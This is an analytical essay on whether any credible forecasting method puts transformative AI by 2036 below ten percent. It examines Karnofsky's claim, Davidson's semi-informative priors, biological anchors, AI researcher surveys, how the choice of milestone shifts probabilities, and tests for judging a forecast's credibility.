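# Does any credible forecasting method put transformative AI by the mid-2030s below ten percent?

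## The 2021 claim of more than ten percent by 2036

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Funders, companies and governments that want to prepare for it need to estimate when it might come. Forecasters have used expert surveys, projections of computing costs, the long record of economic growth and many other methods, and their answers range from a few years to never.

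In 2021, Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He mainly meant AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

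Karnofsky also made a stronger claim about other people's estimates. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that an estimate of 40 or 50% for 2036 seemed understandable to him, but that he would struggle to make sense of one below 10% or above 50%. A person can believe the chance is more than 10% without accepting that stronger claim. Defending it requires showing that no reasonable approach leads to a figure below 10%.

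### Where the date and the threshold came from

The 10% figure and the 2036 date both come from a May 2016 post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Karnofsky (2016) gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within the next twenty years. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also put the chance at 10% or more. He was highly confident only that it would put the chance at 1% or more. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, explains in a footnote to *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) that he chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's.

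Karnofsky's 2016 estimate relied little on formal forecasting. He thought surveys and hardware trends offered "relatively little to go on", so he relied instead on long conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three technical advisers who were also his friends. With a few other researchers, they had listed the main things that people can do and AI could not. The list did not look especially long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's hunches pointed to 10% or more. Karnofsky admitted that the advisers were not a representative sample and that he could not expect undocumented conversations to convince outsiders. Most of the technical reports he cited for the number in 2021 came after his 2016 estimate, so they may still be right, but they were not an independent source of the 10% figure.

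The ten percent figure and the twenty-year horizon reflect a funder's concerns. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that funders should treat something twenty years away as urgent, because philanthropy works by slowly building up organisations and fields and often takes a very long time to pay off. He also used expected value, which multiplies the size of what is at stake by the chance that it matters. The stakes looked so large to him that they more than made up for a discount of the order of "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". If the chance had been negligible, he would still have kept AI as a focus area but given it lower priority.

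Karnofsky wanted the probability to be large enough to be meaningful. He had previously argued against "Pascal's Mugging", the argument that a huge payoff should govern our choices however small its probability, just because we can't prove the probability is even smaller. He thought ten percent was within the range where he could tell one probability from another. For example, he gave a probability of five percent or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within twenty years.

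None of this makes ten percent a natural boundary in the evidence. In expected-value terms, an 8% chance is worth four fifths as much as a 10% chance, and it is hard to think of a funding decision that would change between the two. A method that gives 8% contradicts the wording of the 2021 claim but barely weakens its practical point, though an estimate of half a percent would weaken that point substantially.

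### What was in the 2021 table

Karnofsky summarized his case in a two-part table. The first part gave direct estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. The second covered what he called the burden of proof, meaning how unlikely the idea should seem before anyone looks at the details of AI, and so how good the direct estimates need to be.

| Line of evidence | What Karnofsky took from it | Part of the table |
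|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060, 70% by 2100 | Direct estimate |
| Biological anchors | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055, about 80% by 2100 | Direct estimate |
| Odds against this being the "most important" century | This century looks special even before considering AI | Burden of proof |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100 | Burden of proof |
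| Growth models and economic history | Explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, on one projection | Burden of proof |
| Record of past AI forecasts | Past hype is real but often exaggerated | Burden of proof |

The survey figure is the highest in the table for 2036, but Karnofsky gave it little weight. It came from 352 researchers who estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some of them got a slightly different question and gave much later dates, which suggested to him that the respondents weren't thinking very hard. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he called the survey consistent with his own probabilities "though potentially not very informative".

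Karnofsky relied most on biological anchors, a method devised by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of her method, Karnofsky judged it the best available but conceded that it needs many uncertain assumptions and deserves less trust than models of epidemics or the climate. His own estimates look like slightly lowered versions of hers. He gives a 50% chance by 2060, which she reaches around 2055, and a two-thirds chance by 2100, when she gives about 80%. He explained that if he would be "mildly surprised" not to see something happen, he would normally give it a 60 to 65% chance, but he lowered this to 50% for transformative AI by 2060 out of respect for the burden of proof.

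In another *Forecasting transformative AI* post, Karnofsky worked through several ways of measuring that burden. One starts from the number of centuries. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so the chance that any given one is the most important is small. He replied that civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and that growth and science have been heavily concentrated in the last few hundred years. By his own estimate, this still left the starting odds roughly a hundred times lower than the 15 to 30% he was claiming for this century. The argument concerns the century as a whole, though, and is almost no help in judging 2036 in particular. Nor is the history of AI hype. He concluded that expectations did run too high between 1956 and 1973, but that one such episode is a poor reason to dismiss careful estimates today.

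Growth economics served as a check on plausibility. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI might push that to 100% or more. Such a jump seems less absurd over a longer history, in which growth has mostly been speeding up. Projecting that acceleration forward gives explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, some time between 2043 and 2065, which is after 2036. Karnofsky found the objection from steady growth reasonable, and said that it made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier.

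The remaining row, Davidson's, has a figure below ten percent. He estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost) using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. His central estimate was 8% by the end of 2036, and other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. Karnofsky presented this as a starting point. The figures were lower than his own, "but not much lower", so the evidence about AI itself did not have to raise the probability much to reach his estimate. He added that transformative AI might arrive without full general intelligence, which would make its probability higher.

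This is a fair use of Davidson's work, since Davidson too describes his result as a prior, a probability to be updated on further evidence. But if 8% is a sensible starting point, the claim of more than ten percent depends on other evidence, and in the table only the survey and biological anchors can raise the figure that far. Someone in 2021 who accepted Davidson's central estimate, gave the survey little weight, as Karnofsky himself partly did, and found Cotra's assumptions too doubtful to change their estimate would understandably have ended up below ten percent.

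### What Karnofsky conceded

Karnofsky wrote that his claims contradicted no expert consensus, but that no "active, robust expert consensus" of the kind that supports action on climate change supported them either. No academic field studied the question. He agreed with critics that the people discussing it were a small, rather insular group of similar people. He disagreed only that everyone should wait for a proper field to form, because that might take decades and the technology might arrive sooner.

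Karnofsky also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had produced many of the reports he cited. Outsiders had reviewed most of them. Machine learning researchers reviewed biological anchors, economists reviewed the main report on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability and uncertainty reviewed Davidson's priors. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, though Karnofsky saw no case where a report went against a clear consensus. Nobody had formally reviewed the projection that gives 2043 to 2065, or the study of past AI forecasts. Outside review can catch errors within a report, but it can't do much about the choice of which reports to commission. Open Philanthropy made that choice, and its chief executive had published the ten percent figure in 2016.

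### Probabilities with a date attached

"More than 10% by 2036" is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at any time up to the stated date, so it cannot fall as the date moves later. It depends on the annual hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is h every year, the chance that the event does not happen in n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, and the cumulative probability is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

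Many forecasters instead report a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not. A median alone does not determine the chance by 2036. Someone in 2021 with a median of 2060 and a constant hazard (the same chance every year until the event happens) would give a 23% chance by 2036. Karnofsky had the same median and said only "more than 10%". Someone who thought the event impossible before 2050 but very likely soon afterwards could also have a median of 2060, with a zero chance by 2036. In Karnofsky's table, the survey has a later median than biological anchors (2060 against 2055) but a higher chance by 2036.

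At a constant hazard, the probability that transformative AI arrives by a fixed date also falls with each year that passes without it. A constant hazard that gives exactly 10% over the fifteen years from 2021 is about 0.7% a year. Ten of those years remain in December 2026, and the same hazard gives only 6.8% over them. A forecaster who still says 10% must now assume a higher hazard than before.

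| Date of the forecast | Years left to 2036 | Constant annual hazard that gives 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20 | 0.53% |
| 2021 | 15 | 0.70% |
| December 2026 | 10 | 1.05% |

The same wording therefore makes a stronger claim today, because it requires twice the hazard it did in 2016. But a forecaster who said 15% in 2021 and assumed a constant hazard would still be at just over 10% today.

Real forecasts seldom assume a constant hazard, and Karnofsky's did not. If we read his "more than 10%" as exactly 10%, his three figures imply a hazard of about 0.7% a year up to 2036, 2.4% a year from then until 2060, and 1% a year for the rest of the century. The hazard rises as computing gets cheaper, then falls, presumably because the absence of transformative AI by 2060 would suggest that the problem is harder than it looked. If the hazard was already rising before 2036, less of the original 10%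 has expired than a constant hazard would imply, but the passing of time alone still cannot raise the figure. Someone who said exactly 10% in 2021, and has learned nothing since except that transformative AI has not arrived, should now give a probability between 6.8% and 10%. Justifying a figure above 10% would take evidence from the last five years that AI is coming sooner than it seemed in 2021.

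## How the choice of milestone changes the probability

Forecasters who give a probability for 2036 are often forecasting different events. Some mean AI that can take over a company's programming, and others mean explosive growth of the world economy. Someone can think automated programming is likely by then and explosive growth very unlikely, so we can't tell from the figure alone whether a forecaster disagrees with Karnofsky.

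### From automated coding to explosive growth

Most forecasts concern one of five milestones, or something close to one of them. From the least demanding to the most, they are:

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coding | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
| Top-expert AI | AI does virtually every cognitive task at least as well as the best human experts |
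| AGI at human cost | AI does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and costs no more |
| Full automation | Machines could do every job, physical work included, better and more cheaply than people |
| Explosive growth | The world economy grows by more than 30% a year |

The wording for automated coding comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. The group defines AGI as top-expert AI, which it calls TED-AI. Even one person's forecasts can use different milestones. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the project, gave a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that question could resolve before TED-AI arrives, although Kokotajlo took it to mean something similar at the time.

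Getting from automated coding to top-expert AI means automating everything else that experts do at a desk. Even inside an AI company, programming is only part of the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks that go into AI research and rates how far current AI automates each. Experts outside the company also work in law, medicine and management, where a mistake may take months to show up, whereas a broken program usually fails at once.

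The next gap is cost. An AI that matches the best scientists but costs ten times their salary might still be worth running on important problems, but it would not replace many accountants. This gap is probably the easiest to close, because computing keeps getting cheaper. But AI that matches ordinary workers cheaply might arrive before AI that matches the best experts at any price.

Full automation adds physical work, so it requires capable and affordable robots. People who follow AI closely disagree widely about how long that will take. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated a related milestone, AI that could keep its own population growing if every human died. Cotra, who devised the biological anchors method and now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is nearly imminent. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*,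 thinks it might never happen. They argued about what humanoid robots can do, what companies would have a profit motive to build, and how much of industry relies on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that workers have never written down.

Explosive growth also requires companies to adopt the technology and to build the factories, power stations and mines that a much larger economy needs. So far, adoption has had little measurable effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

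The lag may come less from slow companies than from AI being less capable than its test scores suggest. Epoch AI makes this point about GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted, which suggests that the benchmark leaves out much of what makes jobs hard. If so, the record of today's tools is weak evidence about AI that could do a whole job. A company could put such a system to work much as it takes on a new employee, without redesigning its business around a tool that does half the task, although building power stations would still take time.

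### One profession on both sides of ten percent

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from an October 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned respondents one of two questions about human-level AI, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

One group forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

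| | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 20% chance by | 2031 | 2051 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

Neither group's combined forecast has a published figure for 2036, but we can estimate both. A straight line between the 20% and 50% dates gives HLMI about a 29% chance by 2036. FAOL doesn't reach 10% until 2037, so its chance by 2036 is slightly under 10%. The two forecasts fall on either side of Karnofsky's threshold, although they come from the same profession in the same month.

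The two milestones are also in the wrong order. If jobs consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every job, so HLMI cannot arrive before FAOL. The probability of FAOL by any date should then be at least as high as that of HLMI, but the 50% date for FAOL is 69 years later.

The FAOL date was also more than sixty years later in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Karnofsky's table uses the 2016 survey, and FAOL is the "slightly different question" it mentions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 10% chance of full automation within twenty years, or by 2036. The 10% date then moved to 2050 in the 2022 survey and back to 2037 a year later. Because the probability of full automation by 2036 is just under ten percent in one survey and far under it in another, it is not a very stable objection to Karnofsky.

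### Why the answers differ

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group may have been allowing for a war or some other catastrophe. This can't explain much of the gap, because bringing 29% down to just under 10% would require about a two-thirds chance of a disruption that prevents human-level AI by 2036, and few people believe that.

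Another possibility is that respondents thought of mental work when they read "tasks" but of physical work as well when they read "occupations". The survey contains some evidence against this, since respondents mostly did not see manual skill as the final obstacle. Before forecasting FAOL, they named an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, some of which is physical, came third, followed by management and the arts.

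Some respondents may have answered about adoption, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility, because "full automation of labour" sounds like a description of an economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the question. Since this misreading appears in a specialist review, busy respondents may well have made it too.

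The order of the questions seems at least as likely a cause. The FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be especially hard to automate. They would naturally give a later date for all occupations together after thinking about the hardest case. Researchers could test this by asking a random group the FAOL question without the earlier questions.

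How we should use the figures depends on which explanation is right. If respondents were thinking about adoption, their low FAOL probability describes a different and harder milestone, and is compatible with a high probability for HLMI. If the warm-up questions moved respondents' answers, they had no settled view for the survey to measure, and we should trust both figures less.

### Combining the two questions

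AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, later published an attempt to get a single answer from them. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) argued that HLMI and FAOL are two ways of asking the same thing. Reporting them separately lets readers pick the one they like, and in practice they pick HLMI. Of twenty papers that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI result, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL.

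He therefore pooled the answers, weighting each question equally, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He gives no figure for 2036, but his tables of raw answers show that, with the same weighting, more than half the respondents put the chance by 2033 at 10% or less. The pooled estimate for 2036 is therefore probably close to 10% and could easily be lower.

Pooling accounts for only about half of the drop from HLMI's 29% to just under 10%. The rest comes from Adamczewski's use of the median, the middle answer when all are put in order, where Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities. Many respondents gave full automation almost no chance in the next few decades, while a minority gave it a high one. That minority pulls up the average but hardly affects the median. Pooling the two questions and keeping the average gives a chance of about 19% by 2036.

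Adamczewski has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement but "very low" confidence that the median is, and he chose the median because it has a convenient mathematical property. So whether the pooled survey falls below ten percent for 2036 depends on a choice he does not strongly defend. Pooling is also a problem if the FAOL group were thinking about adoption, because the combined curve then blends two milestones and doesn't give the probability of either.

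### Capability and economic effect

Definitions of advanced AI usually describe either what a system can do or how it changes the world. Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI worldviews contest defined AGI by capability, as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. "Nearly all valuable tasks" can include physical ones. One entry used that interpretation, counted cheap robots among the requirements, and estimated a less than 1% chance of AGI by 2043.

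Other definitions mix the two kinds. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports two forecasts by superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-run questions). In a 2022 forecasting tournament, they gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave only 13% by 2070 for AI that is cheap and "fully substitutable for human labor", or that has a comparably profound effect. The second probability is much lower despite the later date, which makes sense only if the forecasters saw the second event as far more demanding.

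Comparisons between individual forecasters have the same difficulty. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* puts more than a dozen well-known forecasters on one chart under a single definition, that machines could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The company admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

People who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about its effects. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several partners surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Most of the experts expected significant AI progress but no economic transformation in the near term, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026).

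In other cases the disagreement is mainly about capability. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic with American workers. Over half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of the workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more unemployment, and this link was about equally strong.

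In AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. If that chance rises steadily between the two dates, combining it with the survey's HLMI forecast gives about a 9% probability of such a speed-up by 2036. This estimate is rough and shouldn't carry much weight, because it joins answers from different people. It does show how a group that gives HLMI almost a 30% chance by 2036 can still put the chance of a dramatic speed-up by then near or below ten percent.

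### One forecaster, five probabilities

The same thing can happen within one person's views. Suppose a forecaster gives automated coding a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. She then estimates the chance of each later milestone by the same date, assuming the earlier ones have arrived by then. Her numbers are invented, but none is extreme.

| Milestone | Chance by 2036 if the earlier ones arrive by then | Overall chance by 2036 |
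|---|---|---|
| Automated coding | – | 40% |
| Top-expert AI | 75% | 30% |
| AGI at human cost | 85% | 25.5% |
| Full automation | 50% | 12.8% |
| Explosive growth | 50% | 6.4% |

Each overall figure is the one above it multiplied by the new conditional probability. She puts the chance of AGI at human cost well above ten percent and the chance of explosive growth below ten percent, without changing any of her beliefs.

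Much of the fall comes from the deadline. Her 50% for the last step is the chance that explosive growth follows full automation by the deadline, not the chance that it ever does. Full automation could arrive in 2035, leaving no time to build anything. With a deadline of 2050, she might give the same step 90%.

The result is also sensitive to small changes. If she raises each of her four conditional chances by ten percentage points, the probability of explosive growth becomes 11.6%. She might have good reason to do so, because the steps affect one another. Her figure for full automation should be the chance that capable robots arrive when AI as good as the best engineers is already working on them, which is presumably higher than the chance she would give robots today.

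### Which milestone is transformative

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, but he mainly had in mind a capability, the automation of scientific and technological work. This milestone is less demanding than full automation, since science could speed up enormously while machines still couldn't do jobs such as cutting hair. It is probably more demanding than AGI at the cost of human labor, because a good deal of research happens in laboratories and workshops. Grace and colleagues point out in the 2025 journal version of their paper that AI could transform the economy without being general.

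HLMI and FAOL are stricter milestones than transformative AI, because HLMI requires machines to do every task and FAOL requires them to do every occupation. A single job that machines can't do would delay FAOL indefinitely, however much the rest of the world had changed. A probability of just under 10% for FAOL is therefore best read as a minimum for transformative AI, provided respondents answered the question as written. It is hardly evidence that the probability of transformative AI is below 10%.

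Explosive growth is also a stricter milestone because factories take time to build. With ten years left, a low probability may only reflect that delay, which anyone planning for changes in wages or tax revenue needs to account for. But our invented forecaster, who gives explosive growth a 6.4% chance, also gives AGI at human cost about one chance in four, so she would have as much reason as Karnofsky to prepare for AGI.

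A loose definition causes the opposite problem, because existing AI may already meet it. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, already met that definition or came close, though Cotra and others disagreed. If the model did meet it, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 100%, but that figure doesn't help us predict whether a second industrial revolution is coming. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed that instead of arguing over the word "AGI", people forecast AI that could survive and multiply without humans, which she thinks is plausible within five to ten years. Such AI clearly doesn't exist yet, but this milestone is much harder to reach than Karnofsky's.

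A forecasting method counts against Karnofsky's claim only if it gives less than a ten percent chance that AI able to do most of the work of science and technology will exist by 2036. A low probability of explosive growth or of the automation of every job does not count against it, and a high probability of automated coding does not support it unless the forecaster also thinks the later steps can follow by 2036.

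## What makes a forecasting method credible

Before comparing the methods, we need to decide what would make one worth believing. Six tests cover most of it:

- People could later agree whether the milestone had arrived.
- The inputs and steps are public, so someone else can rerun the forecast with different numbers.
- The answer doesn't depend on a single input that has little evidence behind it.
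- The method, or the people using it, did well on related questions in the past.
- The method can tell a 5% chance from a 15% chance.
- It doesn't share data, authors or funders with the methods it agrees with, and its authors don't gain from a particular answer.

No method passes all six. Failing one is a reason to give a method less weight, and seldom a reason to ignore it.

### A milestone that people can check

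In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy tried to find out how accurate past long-range forecasts had been. Many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 included no standard of reliability. By contrast, anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000.

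Forecasts of "transformative AI" are hard to score because people could argue for years over whether a change is as big as the industrial revolution. One solution is to appoint a judge. The 2022 tournament described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance. Making a question precise often moves it away from what we wanted to know. This one will have a clear answer, but the answer depends on Bostrom's standards as well as on AI.

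### Public inputs, and how much depends on each

Nobody can rerun Karnofsky's 2016 estimate because it came from private conversations. Cotra published the inputs to her biological anchors model, so other people could find out which ones were wrong.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traced the model's main error to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of computing go about 30% further every year, but the actual gain was about 200%. She had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main input, and she relied mostly on a single paper about image recognition.

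Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander estimates that the model required effective compute to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. That takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Davidson's 2023 extension of the model had a median date of 2043, which moved to 2030 when John Crox reran it with newer figures from Epoch AI.

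Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by a date that is now a typical median forecast. That low figure depended heavily on an input she had barely researched. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have raised the probability of early dates, even with the same central guess.

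### Accuracy on related questions

The most recent broad check on AI forecasters is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd. It compares eighteen months of forecasts with what happened, covering superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and Todd himself.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress by the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take between six and eighteen. These are some of the forecasts Todd checked:

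| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
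| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress on the first two tests than most forecasters did, so the others missed by more. But his exercise was informal, and he chose which forecasts to include. Forecasts over a single year look more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Most of the other forecasts were fairly close, but the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Superforecasters also don't always do worse than specialists. The two groups were about equally accurate on the near-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

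Todd's misses also have a common cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of his forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Wrong forecasts that share one wrong assumption are closer to one observation than to several. Anyone who always expects fast progress will do well in a period like this and badly in a slow one. Open Philanthropy (2023) reports that, as recently as 2021, an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus found weak signs of the opposite error, in which forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

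A ten-year forecast of transformative AI also involves a different kind of judgement, because the forecaster has to decide whether the trend will last and whether an AI that does well on tests can do the work of science. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so people can greatly underestimate how fast capabilities will improve and still be right about the economy.

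Todd's results therefore count against some low probabilities more than others. Someone who gave 5% for 2036 because they expected AI to improve slowly through 2026 was wrong about the improvement and should now give a higher figure. The results matter much less to the forecast of someone who gave 5% because they doubted that good test scores would ever lead to automated research.

### Whether anyone can forecast ten years ahead

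The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability only with a record of similar events, a theory good enough to calculate with, or a personal record of accuracy. They say none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI. We would not believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year, even if they had an excellent record on elections, because skill at forecasting elections is not evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings.

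Narayanan and Kapoor write about extinction, but much of their argument applies to AI timelines too. Nobody has a record of predicting when AGI will arrive, and past inventions are a poor comparison for it. Their point about theory applies less well, because forecasters can measure the growth of computing and the improvement of AI, and they have nothing similar to measure for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the step from computing to AGI remains guesswork. They call estimates based on the human brain far more tenuous than the models astronomers use for asteroid impacts.

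Direct evidence about long-range forecasting is scarce. Muehlhauser looked for a study without serious flaws that scored a large and varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found none. The best evidence since then is from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examines forecasts from 1988 and 1997. In both years, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change.

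Over 10 and 25 years, experts on nuclear proliferation clearly beat a baseline that used the true frequency of proliferation, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, experts did no better than other forecasters, although both groups beat the baseline. Errors grew with time on both topics, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

This is enough to reject the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but it gives only slight support to forecasts of AI. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". AI changes faster, and there are no earlier AGIs to compare it with. We won't know before 2036 whether people who give ten-year probabilities for AI are well calibrated, meaning that things they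 call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Until then, we can check only their inputs and their shorter-term predictions.

### Telling 5% from 15%

Tetlock's forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and he told them to round to zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. On that scale, 1% and 4% both become zero. Estimates of 6% and 14% both become 10%, so an answer of 10% doesn't show which side of ten percent the forecaster was on.

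A finer scale helps only if the forecaster can use it accurately, and checking that takes many questions. Suppose someone gives fifty unrelated events a 5% chance each. If 5% is correct, six or more of the events will happen only about 4% of the time. If the true chance is 15%, six or more will happen about 78% of the time, so fifty results are usually enough to expose the mistake. Tiny probabilities take far more forecasts to check. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to detect the error of a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1%.

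But no forecaster has made fifty unrelated ten-year forecasts about AI whose deadlines have passed, and the arrival of transformative AI is one event. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, a forecaster who said 5% will have given that outcome a 95% chance and one who said 15% will have given it 85%, which is hardly any reason to prefer one over the other. If it does arrive, the evidence will favour the second forecaster by three to one, which is still modest. Market evidence is also imprecise, because many things besides AI affect interest rates.

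A method that gives 8% is therefore only weak evidence that the true figure is below ten percent.

### One probability or several

A more basic objection came from an academic who reviewed Davidson's report on semi-informative priors and was uncomfortable with using a single set of probabilities for something so uncertain. We give heads a 50% chance both when we know a coin is fair and when we know nothing about how it is weighted, so the number doesn't show how much we know. The reviewer preferred to keep several sets of probabilities, each weighted by our confidence in it. Philosophers call views of this kind "imprecise probability".

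The distinction can change what we should do. Davidson replied with an example in which investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is far away on four of five equally weighted views and near on the fifth. If we average the views, investing is worth 0.6 and not investing is worth 1, so we shouldn't invest. Under the reviewer's preferred rule, we compare how much we could regret each choice. Investing could leave us at most 1 worse off than not investing, but not investing could leave us 2 worse off than investing, so we should invest.

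Davidson said he had wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis. The reviewer thought that if the report had to give one number, its central estimate was about as reasonable as any other. But anyone who accepts the objection should read Davidson's result as a range from 1% to 18%, which doesn't put the probability either above or below ten percent.

### Judging a method by its answer

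To find out whether any credible method gives less than ten percent, we have to judge each method's credibility independently of its answer. If we counted a low figure against a method, we would reject every method that gives one and conclude that all the credible methods agree with Karnofsky. A sceptic could reject methods that give high figures in the same way.

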